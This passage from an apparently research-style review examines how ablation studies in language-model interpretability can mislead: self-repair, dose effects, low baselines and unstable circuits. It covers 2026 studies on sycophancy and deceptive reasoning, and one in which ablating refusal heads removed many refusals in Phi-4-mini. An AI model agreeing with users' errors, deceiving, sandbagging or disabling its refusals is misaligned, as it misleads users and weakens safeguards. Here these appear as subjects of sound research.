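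Rushing and Nanda describe two mechanisms that contribute to self-repair. First, a model rescales the residual stream to a standard size before computing the logits, so if an ablation shrinks the stream, the rescaling magnifies everything left in it. Second, a small number of "anti-erasure" neurons counteract what the head writes, and they do so less once the head is ablated. On this account, self-repair is noisy and has no single cause.

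### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair does have a single cause, which is present before any ablation. Some components always counteract the component that is later ablated. Removing its signal also removes their opposition, so the behaviour falls by less than expected.

They asked four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to judge statements as true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. In every model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried between 53% and 57% of the total effect on the verdict. They set the core to a range of values and placed each value on a scale:

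λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here v is the value they set, m is the midpoint between the core's activations on the two partner statements, and Δ is its activation on the partner minus its activation on the statement. A dose of +1 leaves the core's activation unchanged, 0 removes the signal that separates true from false, and −1 inverts that signal by giving the core the activation it has on the partner.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 8 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner.

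| Value set by the researcher | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | +1 | −1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | +1 |
| 0 | −1.67 | +1.67 |

Zero ablation makes this neuron signal "false" more strongly than a false statement does, rather than removing its signal. This harms the verdict on true statements and strengthens it on false ones, so a researcher who tested only false statements would see the behaviour improve. The dose also differs from pair to pair. If the activations were 7 and 6, zero ablation would give doses of −13 and +13.

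Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much each of many later components supported the correct verdict at each dose. They did this by swapping the component's activation for the one it has on the partner statement and recording how far the logit difference between the right and wrong verdicts fell. The results fitted a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

E is the component's contribution, own is what it contributes when the core's signal is absent, and γ is how strongly it responds to that signal. For one neuron in Gemma-2-9B, own is −0.195 and γ is −0.653. Its contribution is therefore −0.85 in the intact model (dose +1), −0.20 when the core's signal is removed (dose 0) and +0.46 when the signal is inverted (dose −1). Negative values count against the correct answer and positive values count towards it. An ablation study would report that the neuron had begun to compensate for the lost signal,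 although the same linear relationship holds at every dose.

As a simplified case, suppose the core adds 3 to the logit difference directly, and the components that oppose it have slopes that sum to −2. Ablating the core's signal removes both the direct contribution of 3 and the opposing contribution of −2, so the logit difference falls by only 1. If the slopes summed to −3, the logit difference would not change.

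### Does self-repair have one cause?

Of 81 later directions (including single neurons and similar small units) that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Fifty-two of those opposed the core's signal and 16 passed it on. Of the other 13, seven had slopes near zero and six narrowly missed the significance threshold.

A backup that switches on only when the core fails would give a flat line followed by a rise. To check for this, Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line to the doses +1, 0 and −1, then predicted the contributions at +½ and −½. The median error was 9% of the direction's range of response. They also applied the method to the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, where seven of the ten heads they could test followed the law. All seven opposed the signal, even when nothing was ablated.

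This is good evidence that these components, at least, do not switch on in response to ablation. It may also explain why self-repair looked noisy, since ordinary ablations give every prompt a different and unknown dose. The case for a single cause is weaker. The researchers chose the 81 directions because their weights favour or suppress words such as "true" and "wrong", so the 52 to 16 split is weak evidence about components in general. The verdict was always a single token, and the law holds only between −1 and +1, because the response levels off beyond full inversion.

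The results also don't rule out the rescaling mechanism. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the change in three components the researchers audited, but they had replaced the core's signal with another, and doing so doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream. They say a study using deletion should still control for rescaling.

A single component can mask more in some models than in others. When the core was inverted, the Gemma neuron supplied 31% of the logit difference that remained on true statements, while its counterpart in Llama-3-8B supplied 1.7%.

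A single ablation can therefore give a null result for a component that carries the behaviour's signal. If opposing components cancel that signal, the result is correct about the net effect of removing the component, but it doesn't show that the component plays no part. The ablation may also have used a dose that left much of the signal in place. Neither problem depends on the baseline. Ahmad and colleagues kept only statement pairs that the model judged correctly, which gave them as strong a baseline as they could get.

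### Scores that change with the method

Wang and colleagues measured the indirect-object circuit's faithfulness at 87% by mean-ablating whole heads, counting a head as part of the circuit only at certain token positions. This is one of several reasonable ways to ablate the rest of the model, and in 2024 Miller and colleagues tried some of the others. Ablating individual connections instead of whole heads gave much higher scores. When they did this and still distinguished between token positions, the median was well over 100%, even though this version matches the proposed circuit most closely. Scores were lower with resample ablation than with mean ablation, and lower when token positions were ignored. Some variants scored below 0%, which means that the circuit preferred the wrong name.

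The 87% is also an average over prompts whose scores vary widely. Scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent. The outliers probably come from prompts where the intact model barely prefers the right name, which makes the dynamic range tiny.

Miller and colleagues also studied a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that reports the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One of the model's connections carries only token positions. Positions are the same in every prompt, so resample ablation replaces them with identical values and the connection seems unnecessary. Zero ablation removes the positions, which makes the connection essential. Three automatic search methods had appeared to miss part of the correct circuit in this model, but all three recovered it perfectly once Miller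 and colleagues defined the correct circuit by the kind of ablation the methods used.

Zero ablation and mean ablation can rank different heads first. Suppose head A adds 3 to the behaviour's logit on every prompt, while head B adds 2 on prompts that call for the behaviour and subtracts 2 on an equal number that do not. On prompts that call for the behaviour, zeroing A lowers the logit by 3 and zeroing B lowers it by 2, so A ranks first. Mean ablation replaces A's contribution with its average, which is also 3, and B's with 0. Ablating A then has no effect, and B ranks first. In trained language models too, zero ablation can identify a head as the source of an internal feature when mean ablation of that head does not weaken the feature at all.

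In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) measured how often such rankings disagree in a model of the fruit fly's visual system. The model has only 604 kinds of connection, few enough to ablate every one. Dhawan ranked them under three methods: zero ablation, replacement with an average from other films, and replacement with activity from a contrasting film. Across ten trained copies of the model, an average of 6.6 connections were in the top 20 under all three methods for one behaviour, and 5.3 for another. The second behaviour was weak, at most about 2% as strong as the first in six of the copies, and Dhawan warns that some effects expressed as a fraction of it are unreliable.

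### The prompts behind the average

Mean ablation also depends on the reference prompts. Ahmad and colleagues show that when a component separates two classes of prompt, the average dose is 2q − 1, where q is the share of reference prompts in the same class as the tested prompt. The average dose is therefore 0 when the reference prompts are split evenly between the two classes.

The choice of prompts to average over matters when a behaviour is rare. Suppose that in the 32-layer model that shows a behaviour on 12 of 200 prompts, one component is active on those 12 and inactive on the rest. If the researcher averages over all 200 prompts, q is 0.06 and the dose on the 12 is −0.88, close to the component's state when the behaviour is absent. If they average over only the 12, the dose is +1, so the ablation leaves the signal unchanged and the researcher records a null result.

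Dhawan found the same fault in a test of sufficiency. The test kept a small set of connections and replaced every other connection's activity with its average over the film shown to the model. In 16 of 20 cases, a search found a set that reproduced the model's response to at least six of eight films, and the median set had 4.5 connections. But only three of the 16 sets contained any path from the light receptors to the output. Because the averages came from the same film, the supposedly ablated connections still passed on information about it. When Dhawan set the other connections to zero instead, no search found a sufficient set of 60 or fewer connections in any of the ten copies.

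Checking for a path from input to output takes little work and would expose such a set. In a transformer, though, the residual stream connects nearly all components, so a researcher would have to check the specific connections that the claimed circuit includes.

### Errors in the code and variation between inputs

In GPT-2 small, Huang's misplaced hook (a hook is code that changes a value inside a running model) gave head effects almost unrelated to the correct ones. The same happened in DistilGPT2, where the correlation was 0.001. Huang's code now runs tests before each experiment to confirm that the hook zeroes only the requested head's slice and that removing the hook restores the original output exactly. Huang used only zero ablation, however, so we don't know whether mean ablation would rank the same five heads first.

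Even a correct ablation has different effects on different inputs. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, computed the exact effect of every connection in GPT-2 small on each input separately. The standard deviation of a connection's effect was often close to half the mean. A common approximation that avoids running every ablation was noisier, with standard deviations that often exceeded the mean.

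Variation of that size matters little when there are many inputs. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the standard error of the average effect over 200 prompts is about 3.5% of the mean. With only the 12 prompts that show a rare behaviour, it is 14%, and components with similar effects could easily swap places in the ranking.

Small errors in the ranking become large differences between circuits, because each component is either included or left out. Méloux and colleagues resampled their datasets 100 times with replacement and extracted a new circuit each time using the fast methods. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either. The average overlap was 0.561, so two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72. Drawing fresh datasets or paraphrasing the prompts gave overlaps of about 0.8. They tentatively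 suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under resampling exceeds 0.8.

Changing the search settings made a larger difference. On the greater-than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one choice of settings gave a circuit of 10 connections and another gave a circuit of 28, with only three connections in common. Yet the two circuits matched the full model about equally well, each giving a different answer from the full model on roughly a fifth of the inputs.

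### When a second set matters too

The two small circuits could each be a poor approximation of one true mechanism. In *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, Jiang and Zhang (2026) used ablation to test directly for a second location in Mamba-2. This language model carries a compressed running state from token to token, whereas a transformer looks back over the whole text. Gates control how strongly each token writes to that state. Some heads, which Jiang and Zhang call specialists, open their gates for the marker at the start of a text but not for other boundaries such as newlines.

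By the usual standards, the specialist heads had been localised well. The larger model (2.7 billion parameters) retrieved a fact planted in a long text in all 30 trials. Ablating the specialists cut this to zero, while ablating an equal number of random heads left it at 30. Ablating the non-specialist heads with the strongest gate activity, matched in number layer by layer, did not reduce it either.

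Jiang and Zhang then selected the heads with the highest activation instead. In the larger model this gave 254 heads, of which only 13 were also specialists. The table shows how much ablating each set raised the model's loss, in nats, beyond the rise from ablating the same number of random heads. The last two columns leave out the heads the sets share.

| Model and text predicted | Specialists | Top-activation heads | Specialists, shared heads left out | Top-activation heads, shared heads left out |
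|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, start of text | 0.81 | 3.22 | −1.11 | 2.01 |
| 1.3B, newlines | 1.76 | 8.24 | −1.29 | 3.53 |
| 2.7B, start of text | 1.70 | 2.40 | 0.82 | −0.16 |
| 2.7B, newlines | 6.79 | 7.34 | 6.58 | 1.68 |

In every row, ablating either full set does more damage than ablating random heads, so a researcher who had found only one set could have published it as the circuit. In the last two columns, which leave out the shared heads, both sets still do more damage than random heads only for newlines in the larger model. In the other three rows, one of the sets does no more damage than random heads. The data are therefore strong evidence that the specialists are not the whole mechanism, but they show two separate working sets in only one of four cases, which is less clear-cut than the paper's title suggests.

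The result also depended on where Jiang and Zhang intervened. They had picked the specialist heads by their gates, but disturbing the input to those gates changed the loss by at most 0.16 nats, so with this test alone they would have found almost no effect. Suppressing the output of the same heads raised the loss by 1.5 to 7.3 nats.

The location of a behaviour can also differ between trained copies of a model, so localising it in one copy is weak evidence about where it is in another. Dhawan examined 50 copies of the fly model with the same wiring and training task. Silencing the cells that detect motion removed most of the tested behaviour in 40 copies, but two copies still met the criterion for the full behaviour.

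### Further checks, and their limits at a floor

Joint ablation tests whether two components compensate for each other by comparing the effect of ablating both with the sum of their separate effects. If either component can produce the behaviour alone, only ablating both removes it. Jiang and Zhang ablated the specialists together with heads that respond to two kinds of boundary. This raised the larger model's loss on newlines by 9.36 nats, while the separate effects summed to 6.63 nats. On text just after the start marker, the joint effect was smaller than the sum.

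With 12 occurrences in 200 prompts, joint ablation works only for pairs that the researcher names in advance. Removing the behaviour from all 12 prompts gives p = 0.0005, which is convincing for one planned pair. But 32 layers form 496 pairs, and correcting for that many tests raises the requirement to at least 15 disappearances, more than the 12 available. The model's weights can help the researcher choose which pairs to test. Ahmad and colleagues found that the components most strongly coupled to the core tended to be those whose input weights aligned best with the core's output (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models). Computing the alignment takes no prompts, so a low baseline does not affect it.

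A low baseline also distorts the comparison between the joint effect and the sum of the individual effects. If ablating either of two layers alone removes the behaviour from 8 of the 12 prompts, the sum is 16, but ablating both cannot remove it from more than 12. The joint effect is then smaller than the sum whether or not the layers interact.

Components that oppose the behaviour are easier to find, because ablating one should make the behaviour more common. If the researcher then ablates the candidate with that component still ablated, the candidate's full effect should appear from a higher baseline.

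The simplest check is to repeat the experiment with a second type of ablation. If zero and mean ablation both reduce the behaviour by a similar amount, the reduction is less likely to be damage from an unfamiliar activation. But if the behaviour is already at floor, neither ablation can reduce it, whatever the component does, so two null results that agree add no evidence about the component. Researchers should also report which prompts they used to compute the mean activation.

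A dose series ablates at several strengths instead of one. Méloux and colleagues recommend something similar, because the circuit they found in GPT-2 small changed with the strength of the disturbance. A steady decline over four or five doses is more persuasive than one low count, and the shape of the curve can distinguish a backup component that switches on from an opposing component that responds in proportion. If another component exactly cancels the ablation's effect, the curve is flat at every dose, and only ablating both together would reveal the cancellation.

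If a weak behaviour is scored by yes-or-no counts, a dose series fails like any other ablation, because every dose gives a count near zero. A graded score may avoid this problem, though Ahmad and colleagues tested their law only on statements that the model judged correctly. The researcher can also start from the partner prompts, where the behaviour is absent, and raise the signal step by step. The count can then rise, but this tests whether the signal is sufficient for the behaviour rather than necessary. Both versions need matched pairs of prompts, which are hard to write when nobody knows what triggers the behaviour.

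The last check is to remove the first set of components and search the ablated model for a second set. This suits strong behaviours that partly survive the first ablation. When the behaviour is rare, a successful first ablation leaves few or no occurrences for the second search to reduce. If the first ablation halves the count from 12 to 6, a later ablation has to remove all 6 to be statistically significant, even without correcting for multiple tests. If the first ablation removes all 12, a second search can't measure any further reduction.

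Jiang and Zhang's procedure avoids that loss. The researcher uses a different method to select a second set in the intact model, then separately ablates the part of each set that is not in the other. This takes two extra ablation runs, both starting from the original baseline. That baseline must still be high enough to detect the effect of ablating part of a set, which will usually be smaller than the effect of ablating the whole set.

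## Studies of refusal, sycophancy and other behaviours

Much of the evidence on ablation comes from small models and short artificial tasks. Four studies from 2026 applied it to larger models, mostly of 2 to 72 billion parameters, and to behaviours that a user would notice: asking a question instead of answering, writing a wrong sign in a calculation, refusing a request, and agreeing with a mistaken user. The baseline rates of these behaviours range from 1% to 100%, and an ablation that leaves the rate unchanged means something different at each end.

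### Questions in place of answers

In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) gave six models 100 requests that mildly conflict with common values, such as writing a cheerful reply to a grieving friend. Llama-3.3-70B, the only model whose internals the study examined, responded to 42 of them with a clarifying question instead of an answer, which Jalal-Kamali calls a derail. Derailing was a good target for ablation because it occurred nearly half the time. The same model never resisted an instruction to leave its values out of its reasoning in 100 prompts, so ablation could not have reduced that resistance.

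Jalal-Kamali split the requests into two halves and used one to find a direction for derailing. The direction was the average layer-40 activation at the last token of the prompts that led to derails, minus the average for the other prompts in that half. Jalal-Kamali then removed this direction from the residual stream at all 80 layers while the model answered the other half, and repeated the test with the halves swapped. A panel of language models judged which answers were derails.

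| Test half | Derails, intact model | Chosen direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 21 of 50 | 9 of 50 | 19 of 50 |
| Second | 23 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 23 of 50 |

In the first half, 14 derails disappeared and two new ones appeared (p = 0.004). In the second half, 18 disappeared and none appeared (p < 0.0001). With 21 to 23 derails at baseline, the smallest detectable reduction is about a third if no new ones appear. The observed reductions of 57% and 78% were well above that.

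Removing the random direction changed the wording of 42 of the 50 answers in the first half and 44 in the second, but hardly changed the number of derails. The control therefore had some effect, though it may still have been much milder than the main ablation. Under deterministic decoding, one changed word can alter everything after it, so a tiny disturbance can produce a different text. The residual stream also probably varies far more along a direction that separates two groups of prompts than along a random direction in its 8,192-dimensional space, so ablating the separating direction removes more. A direction that separates two unrelated groups of prompts would be a stricter control.

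Jalal-Kamali used only one random direction per half, so the permutation p-value cannot fall below 0.5. This matters less for directions than for heads or layers, because random directions in such a large space probably have similar effects, whereas a random set of heads may include one that the whole model depends on.

The study claims that the direction accounts for most of the behaviour but not all of it, which is consistent with some derails surviving the ablation. The directions from the two halves were also similar (a cosine similarity of 0.82). But the ablation covered every layer at once, so it does not show which layers produce derails. Ablating one layer at a time could help show this, but even with this baseline of 21 derails, the effect of a single layer would be significant after correction for 80 layers only if ablating it removed at least 12 of them.

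### Wrong signs in mathematics

A language model sometimes gets a long calculation right except for a plus or minus sign. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) studied this error in five models on two tasks, computing determinants of 4×4 matrices and integrating by parts. The signs in both tasks follow fixed rules, so the researchers could find the exact token at which a solution went wrong.

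Sign errors are rare in some of these models. Gemma-3-27B made 218 usable ones on 4,050 determinant problems, or about 5%. Agarwal and colleagues collected these errors rather than trying to lower their rate. They replayed each solution token by token up to the wrong sign and measured that sign's lead, which is its logit minus the other sign's. This gave them a graded score on cases where the error was certain to be present. Selecting cases this way would risk regression to the mean if the model had sampled its answers, but it decoded at a temperature of zero and the replay used the same text.

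The researchers chose their targets on 1,000 cases, including correct solutions, and kept another 2,253 for testing. They then ablated single attention heads, single MLP layers, and a set of late MLP layers together. For the MLP layers, they removed only the part of the output along a "sign direction", the difference between the model's output weights for the minus and plus tokens.

The paper's tables include larger single-head effects than the 0.46 logits its summary gives as the maximum. In Gemma on integration by parts, ablating one head lowered the wrong sign's lead by 1.01 logits on the discovery cases, and ablating another raised it by 1.36. On the held-out cases, the two effects shrank to −0.45 and +0.51. The 0.46 figure comes from a head in Phi-4, and that effect vanished when the researchers repeated the run.

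The claim about heads also covers only the five to 12 heads that the researchers tested per model and task. They chose these mostly by the strength of each head's direct effect on the output. That ranking missed the indirect influence of Gemma's heads, which had almost no direct effect. Ablating all of Gemma's candidate heads that supported the wrong sign reduced the held-out lead by 0.80 logits, less than the 0.91 from ablating the MLP set.

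Ablating a single MLP layer had little effect except in Llama-3.3-70B, where ablating the strongest one cut the lead by 3.46 logits. Ablating the whole set had a much larger effect. The table shows some of the held-out results, with the effect of ablating 40 random sets of five layers for comparison.

| Model and task | Change in lead, chosen layers | Change in lead, random sets: mean (range) | Wrong signs reversed, chosen layers | Wrong signs reversed, random sets (mean) |
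|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, integration | −7.09 | −0.29 (−0.96 to +0.69) | 1 of 21 | 0.1 |
| Llama, determinants | −4.25 | −0.67 (−1.42 to +0.16) | 41 of 192 | 11.5 |
| Qwen, determinants | −2.52 | −0.42 (−1.47 to +0.17) | 24 of 147 | 2.1 |
| Gemma, determinants | −1.24 | +0.49 (−0.36 to +1.31) | 22 of 126 | 5.5 |
| Mistral, determinants | −0.32 | −0.23 (−0.57 to +0.16) | 11 of 142 | 4.0 |
| Phi, determinants | −0.19 | −2.70 (−4.47 to −1.27) | 2 of 150 | 3.4 |

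Across both tasks, the lead fell by 0.9 to 7.1 logits in Llama, Qwen and Gemma, more than it did under any of the 40 random sets. Qwen's result on integration by parts is the weakest. It rests on 26 cases, and the researchers treat it as descriptive. Forty draws cannot give a p-value below 0.024, so no single result could be significant after a Bonferroni correction for ten combinations of model and task. That would take at least 199 draws. But Llama's fall on integration was more than seven times the largest random one, so more draws probably wouldn't change the conclusion.

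The spread of the random sets also indicates the smallest effect the design could have detected. Outside Phi, a fall of 1.5 logits would have exceeded the effect of every random set in every held-out comparison. In Phi's determinants, the fall would have needed to be 4.5 logits.

Part of the effect follows from the method. The lead is measured along the same direction that the ablation removes, and the researchers chose their layers largely for how strongly they push along it. Removing that push should lower the lead unless other layers compensate. Ablating random layers that push only weakly along this direction removes little, so the random sets match the chosen ones in number of layers but not in the size of the disturbance. The experiment also shows that, in three models, the rest of the network did not compensate for losing the whole set, although losing a single layer usually made little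 difference.

### Leads of at least two logits, and the flat result in Phi

Agarwal and colleagues report the joint results separately for cases in which the wrong sign began with a lead of at least 2 logits. They argue that a lead of 0.3 leaves no room for a fall of 3, but a difference between two logits can drop below zero. However, the chosen layers may give the wrong sign little net support in nearly tied cases, so including those cases in the average dilutes the effect. Only 49 of Gemma's 126 held-out determinant errors had a lead of at least 2. Ablation cut the lead by 3.15 logits in those 49 cases, compared with 1.24 across all 126. The published averages for random sets cover all the cases, so the 3.15 figure has no exact control.

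The researchers also claim that ablating one head has less effect than ablating one layer, which in turn has less effect than ablating the chosen set. They call this claim vacuous for Phi-4, where all three effects are close to zero. On determinants, ablating the random sets in Phi-4 lowered the lead far more than ablating the chosen set did.

In Phi, the wrong sign's median lead on determinants was 17.8 logits, which left ample room for a fall, so the flat result is not a floor effect. Mean-ablating the 15 layers that pushed hardest towards the wrong sign lowered the lead by only 1.34 logits on determinants and raised it by 2.23 on integration. This counts against the idea that those layers are necessary. The researchers report a null result and attribute it to about 15 layers writing the sign redundantly.

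The layers also contribute to correct signs. On determinants, the joint ablation cut the lead of correct signs by 2.63 logits in Gemma and 3.02 in Mistral, more than it cut the lead of wrong ones. The researchers also subtracted three times the sign component at the main layers. In Llama, this changed 131 of 138 correctly written minus signs and none of 72 correctly written plus signs. They conclude that the direction represents "minus" and not "mistake". A researcher who tested only the errors could have believed that these layers were specific to errors.

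### When the score changes and the answer does not

In Llama, ablation cut the wrong sign's lead over the right one on integration by parts from 14.61 logits to 7.52, but only one of 21 signs changed, because a lead of 7.52 still makes the wrong sign about 1,800 times as likely. A stronger intervention in Phi, which also disabled some attention heads, cut the lead by about 7 logits but changed no signs, because the average lead was around 20.

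Refusal is the clearest example of this gap. *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) looked for the attention heads that turn the detection of a sensitive topic into a refusal. It covered politically sensitive questions about China in Qwen3-8B, and harmful requests in Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B. Frank paired each sensitive prompt with a similar harmless one and measured how much less likely the model was to give the harmless prompt's answer when it read the sensitive prompt instead. Frank then replaced one head's activation with its activation on the harmless prompt and recorded how much of this drop disappeared.

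The key head in each model, which Frank calls the gate, accounted for 1.13% of the gap in Qwen, 3.37% in Phi and 8.45% in Gemma. Even the smallest effect is unlikely to be noise. Frank randomly reversed the signs of the Qwen results 10,000 times, and no reversed set gave as strong a combination of necessity and sufficiency as the real data. This tests whether the head has an effect, but not whether it has a larger effect than other heads.

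As a control, Frank ablated ten random heads at similar depths in Qwen, using 20 pairs of prompts. Ablating the gate weakened later heads' contributions to refusal by 10.5% on average. Ablating a random head weakened them by 3.9% on average and 7.7% at most. The gate had a larger effect than all ten random heads, but with only ten to compare against, the p-value is 0.09.

Phi refused all 30 harmful requests both before and after the ablation of its gate. The two findings are compatible. Suppose a model refuses with odds of e⁵ to 1, or 99.3% of the time. Cutting the log odds by 3.37% lowers the refusal rate to 99.2%, which no test on 30 prompts could detect. The same ceiling effect appeared on Huang's copying task. With 30 refusals at baseline, Frank's test had an 80% chance of detecting an ablation that removed about a quarter of them. Even when the model still refuses all 30 requests, the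 true loss could be nearly 10%.

When Frank ablated more heads in Phi, refusals fell to 28 of 30 with five heads in the gate's layer and to 18 of 30 with 26 heads across several layers. A similarly broad ablation in Gemma changed only one of 30 refusals. In a later experiment, people who did not know which ablation had been used judged whether Phi had refused. Ablating groups of heads across layers removed many or most of the refusals, but the results for one head, or for heads within one layer, were inconclusive.

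Neither experiment on Phi's answers included a group of random heads as a control, so the large reductions may come from those particular heads or from losing any ten or 26 heads in comparable layers. The yes-or-no refusal label also does not distinguish helpful answers from garbled ones.

Frank also tested whether an internal measure could stand in for refusal. Across 96 human-judged answers, the change in a projection of the residual stream correlated with refusal at 0.43. After Frank removed the average differences between the types of ablation, the correlation was −0.09. This is only weak evidence of no relation, because the interval ran from −0.38 to 0.22 and three of the five types hardly varied in outcome. But it doesn't support using the internal score to predict refusal on a particular prompt. Consistent with this, Frank describes the gate as a trigger within a wider process and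 does not treat internal measures as a substitute for generated answers.

### Sycophancy, and ablations with opposite effects

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* argues that models often register a user's mistake but still agree with it. In its sycophancy prompts, the user gives a wrong answer to a trivia question and asks whether it is correct. In its "factual lying" prompts, the model judges whether a statement is true. The study uses "lying" only for an internal signal that separates true statements from false ones, and makes no claim about intent.

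The study ranked attention heads on each task by how much their output differed between correct and incorrect claims, and kept the heads that ranked near the top on both tasks. Across 12 models, the two tasks shared between 40% and 87% of their top heads, with a median of 67%. Zeroing the shared heads made Gemma-2-2B agree with wrong users 81% of the time, up from 28%, while its accuracy on true-or-false questions went from 69% to 70%. These heads seem to help the model disagree with users who are wrong, so ablating them makes sycophancy more common.

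An appendix lists experiments that did not work, and these complicate the "shared circuit" of the title. In Llama-3.1-70B, which agreed with wrong users 39% of the time, mean-ablating the shared heads changed the rate by +3.5 percentage points, with an interval from −10 to +17. With an interval that wide, the minimum detectable effect is about 19 points. Removing a sycophancy direction from the same model raised the rate by 10.5 points, and the head-ablation experiment would probably have missed an effect of that size.

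The paper uses baseline agreement rates to explain the results for two other models, but neither explanation fits. Llama-3.3-70B agreed only 3.5% of the time, which the paper says left little headroom. That baseline left little room for a decrease, but ablation was expected to raise the rate, and removing the sycophancy direction did raise it by 27 points. Qwen3-8B agreed 100% of the time, which the paper says left no room for a decrease. In fact, it left no room for an increase, and zeroing the shared heads lowered the rate by 61 points. A researcher who has not predicted the direction of an effect can use the baseline to explain away a null result at either end of the scale.

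Both have better explanations. In the two 70-billion-parameter Llamas, the shared set makes up only about 1% of the heads, so other heads may compensate, as the paper suggests for Llama-3.1. In Qwen, a milder ablation may have reduced the model's confidence without changing its answer. Swapping in activations from prompts with correct claims shifted the logit difference slightly, by −0.31.

Zeroing the shared heads made Gemma-2-2B agree more but Qwen3-8B agree less, which is a larger problem for the title. The graded score likewise rose by 3.91 logits in Gemma and fell by 1.64 in Qwen, and it rose by 4.60 in Llama-3.3-70B. Zeroing random heads with output weights of the same size changed the score much less, by +0.61 in Gemma, −0.01 in Qwen and +0.17 in Llama, so the shared heads' effects in these models are unlikely to be general damage. In Mistral-7B, however, zeroing the shared heads raised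 the score by 0.45, barely more than the 0.31 from matched random heads.

A one-sided test can also hide a reversed effect. On the study's measure of necessity under mean ablation, Mistral-7B scored +12.9% and Llama-3.3-70B scored −20.1%, compared with −3.4% for random heads in the same Llama model. The paper reports a p-value of 1.0 for the Llama result and describes it as indistinguishable from random. Such a high p-value for the largest effect in the comparison suggests that the test was one-sided, and so treated an effect in the unexpected direction as no effect.

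When the models were prompted to agree with an opinion, ablating the heads common to all three tasks moved Gemma-2-2B towards agreement and Llama-3.3-70B away from it. The study therefore does not claim that these heads play a consistent role in agreeing with opinions. Its claim about sycophancy would benefit from the same caution.

The "lying" half of the title has little support from ablation. If zeroing the heads leaves a model just as good at judging statements, the model does not need them for that task. Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 50% both before and after ablation, which is no better than guessing, so its result cannot show whether the model needs the heads. The evidence for sharing between the two tasks comes from the overlap in rankings and from restoration tests, in which connections had closely matching effects on both tasks in Gemma-2-2B and Phi-4 (correlations above 0.97). This evidence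 supports saying that the same heads respond to false claims in both settings, but it does not show that they have the same function in all 12 models.

### Behaviours with a baseline below 10%

A limited search found no ablation study of deception or sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test) that reported a baseline below 10%, although one may exist. The design of *The Point of No Return* (2026) would suit such a study. The paper looks for attention heads behind deceptive sentences in a model's reasoning, and scores the probability of the deceptive sentence instead of counting lies. On a bluffing task, it selects the smallest set of heads that lowers this probability by at least half, then tests that set on held-out examples and in four other environments.

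The controls include random heads, random heads from the same layers, and the chosen heads given activations from other deceptive sentences. The third control disturbs the chosen heads but leaves the signal for deception in place, so a large effect there would mean that the disturbance alone caused it. The "at least half" rule would need care with a rare behaviour, because a fall in probability from 2% to 1% would satisfy it.

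Some models in the other studies did have low baselines, and their results show the problem this causes. In Llama-3.3-70B, the successful ablation raised the rate of sycophancy, so it is evidence about what suppresses sycophancy but does not locate what produces the remaining 3.5%.

The sycophancy study's sufficiency test ablated all of Phi-4's attention heads and then restored the shared ones in order. The intact model agreed with wrong users on only 1% of prompts. With a single head restored, it agreed on 41%, or 41 times the baseline. The paper warns that low baselines inflate such ratios and recommends using the absolute change. The more basic problem is that 41% is far above the intact model's rate, so by the usual definition of faithfulness, that head fails to reproduce Phi-4's behaviour.

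Qwen3-8B refused nine of Frank's 120 political prompts, or 7.5%. Frank did not count refusals after ablating Qwen's gate, and the drop would have been significant only if the ablation had removed at least six of the nine. Scoring errors also matter at rates this low. In a steering experiment, human checks raised the estimated refusal rate across Qwen's outputs at all steering strengths from 4.7% to 7.9%.

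However, the refusals behind the 7.5% average were almost all on one topic. Qwen refused all eight prompts about Tiananmen and only one of the other 112. On the Tiananmen prompts, subtracting increasing amounts of a direction for sensitive topics steadily reduced refusals from 100% to zero. Before concluding that a behaviour is too rare to study, a researcher should check whether it is common on some identifiable kind of prompt. The result would then apply only to that kind of prompt, and eight prompts are too few for a sweep. But writing more prompts about one topic is easier than finding hundreds of scattered refusals.

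The table compares the main experiments. The sycophancy study has two rows because its models' baselines differ so much.

| Study and behaviour | Baseline | Ablation | Control | Result | What the design could have detected | Researchers' claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jalal-Kamali: clarifying questions in Llama-3.3-70B | 21 and 23 of 50 | One direction, at all layers | One random direction per half | 9 and 5 of 50; random 19 and 23 | Removal of about a third | The direction carries most of the behaviour |
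| Agarwal and colleagues: wrong signs in five models | Graded lead, with a median of 17.8 logits for Phi's determinants | Sign direction in a set of late MLP layers | 40 random sets of layers | Falls of 0.9 to 7.1 logits in three models; flat in Phi | A fall of about 1.5 logits; 4.5 for Phi's determinants | The set is necessary in some models, but location does not predict control |
| Frank: refusal in Phi-4-mini | 30 of 30 | One head | None for generated answers | 30 of 30 | Removal of about a quarter | The head is a trigger, not the whole mechanism |
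| *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*: sycophancy in three models | 28%, 39% and 100% | Shared heads, zeroed or mean-ablated | Random heads, some matched for size of output weights | +53 points in Gemma-2-2B, no clear change in Llama-3.1-70B, −61 in Qwen3-8B | A change of about 19 points in Llama-3.1-70B | Sycophancy and lying share a circuit |
| The same study: sycophancy in Llama-3.3-70B | 3.5% | Shared heads mean-ablated; separately, one direction removed | Random heads for the head ablation | +3 points; +27 points | A large rise, but a fall of 3.5 points at most | The low baseline explains the weak effect of the head ablation |

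## What the evidence allows researchers to claim

Researchers have drawn different conclusions from similar ablations. Some concluded that they had found a trigger within a wider process, and others that they had found a shared circuit. A weak baseline makes interpretation even harder, because when an ablation produces no change there are several possible explanations, some of which concern only the experiment and not the model.

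### A ladder of claims

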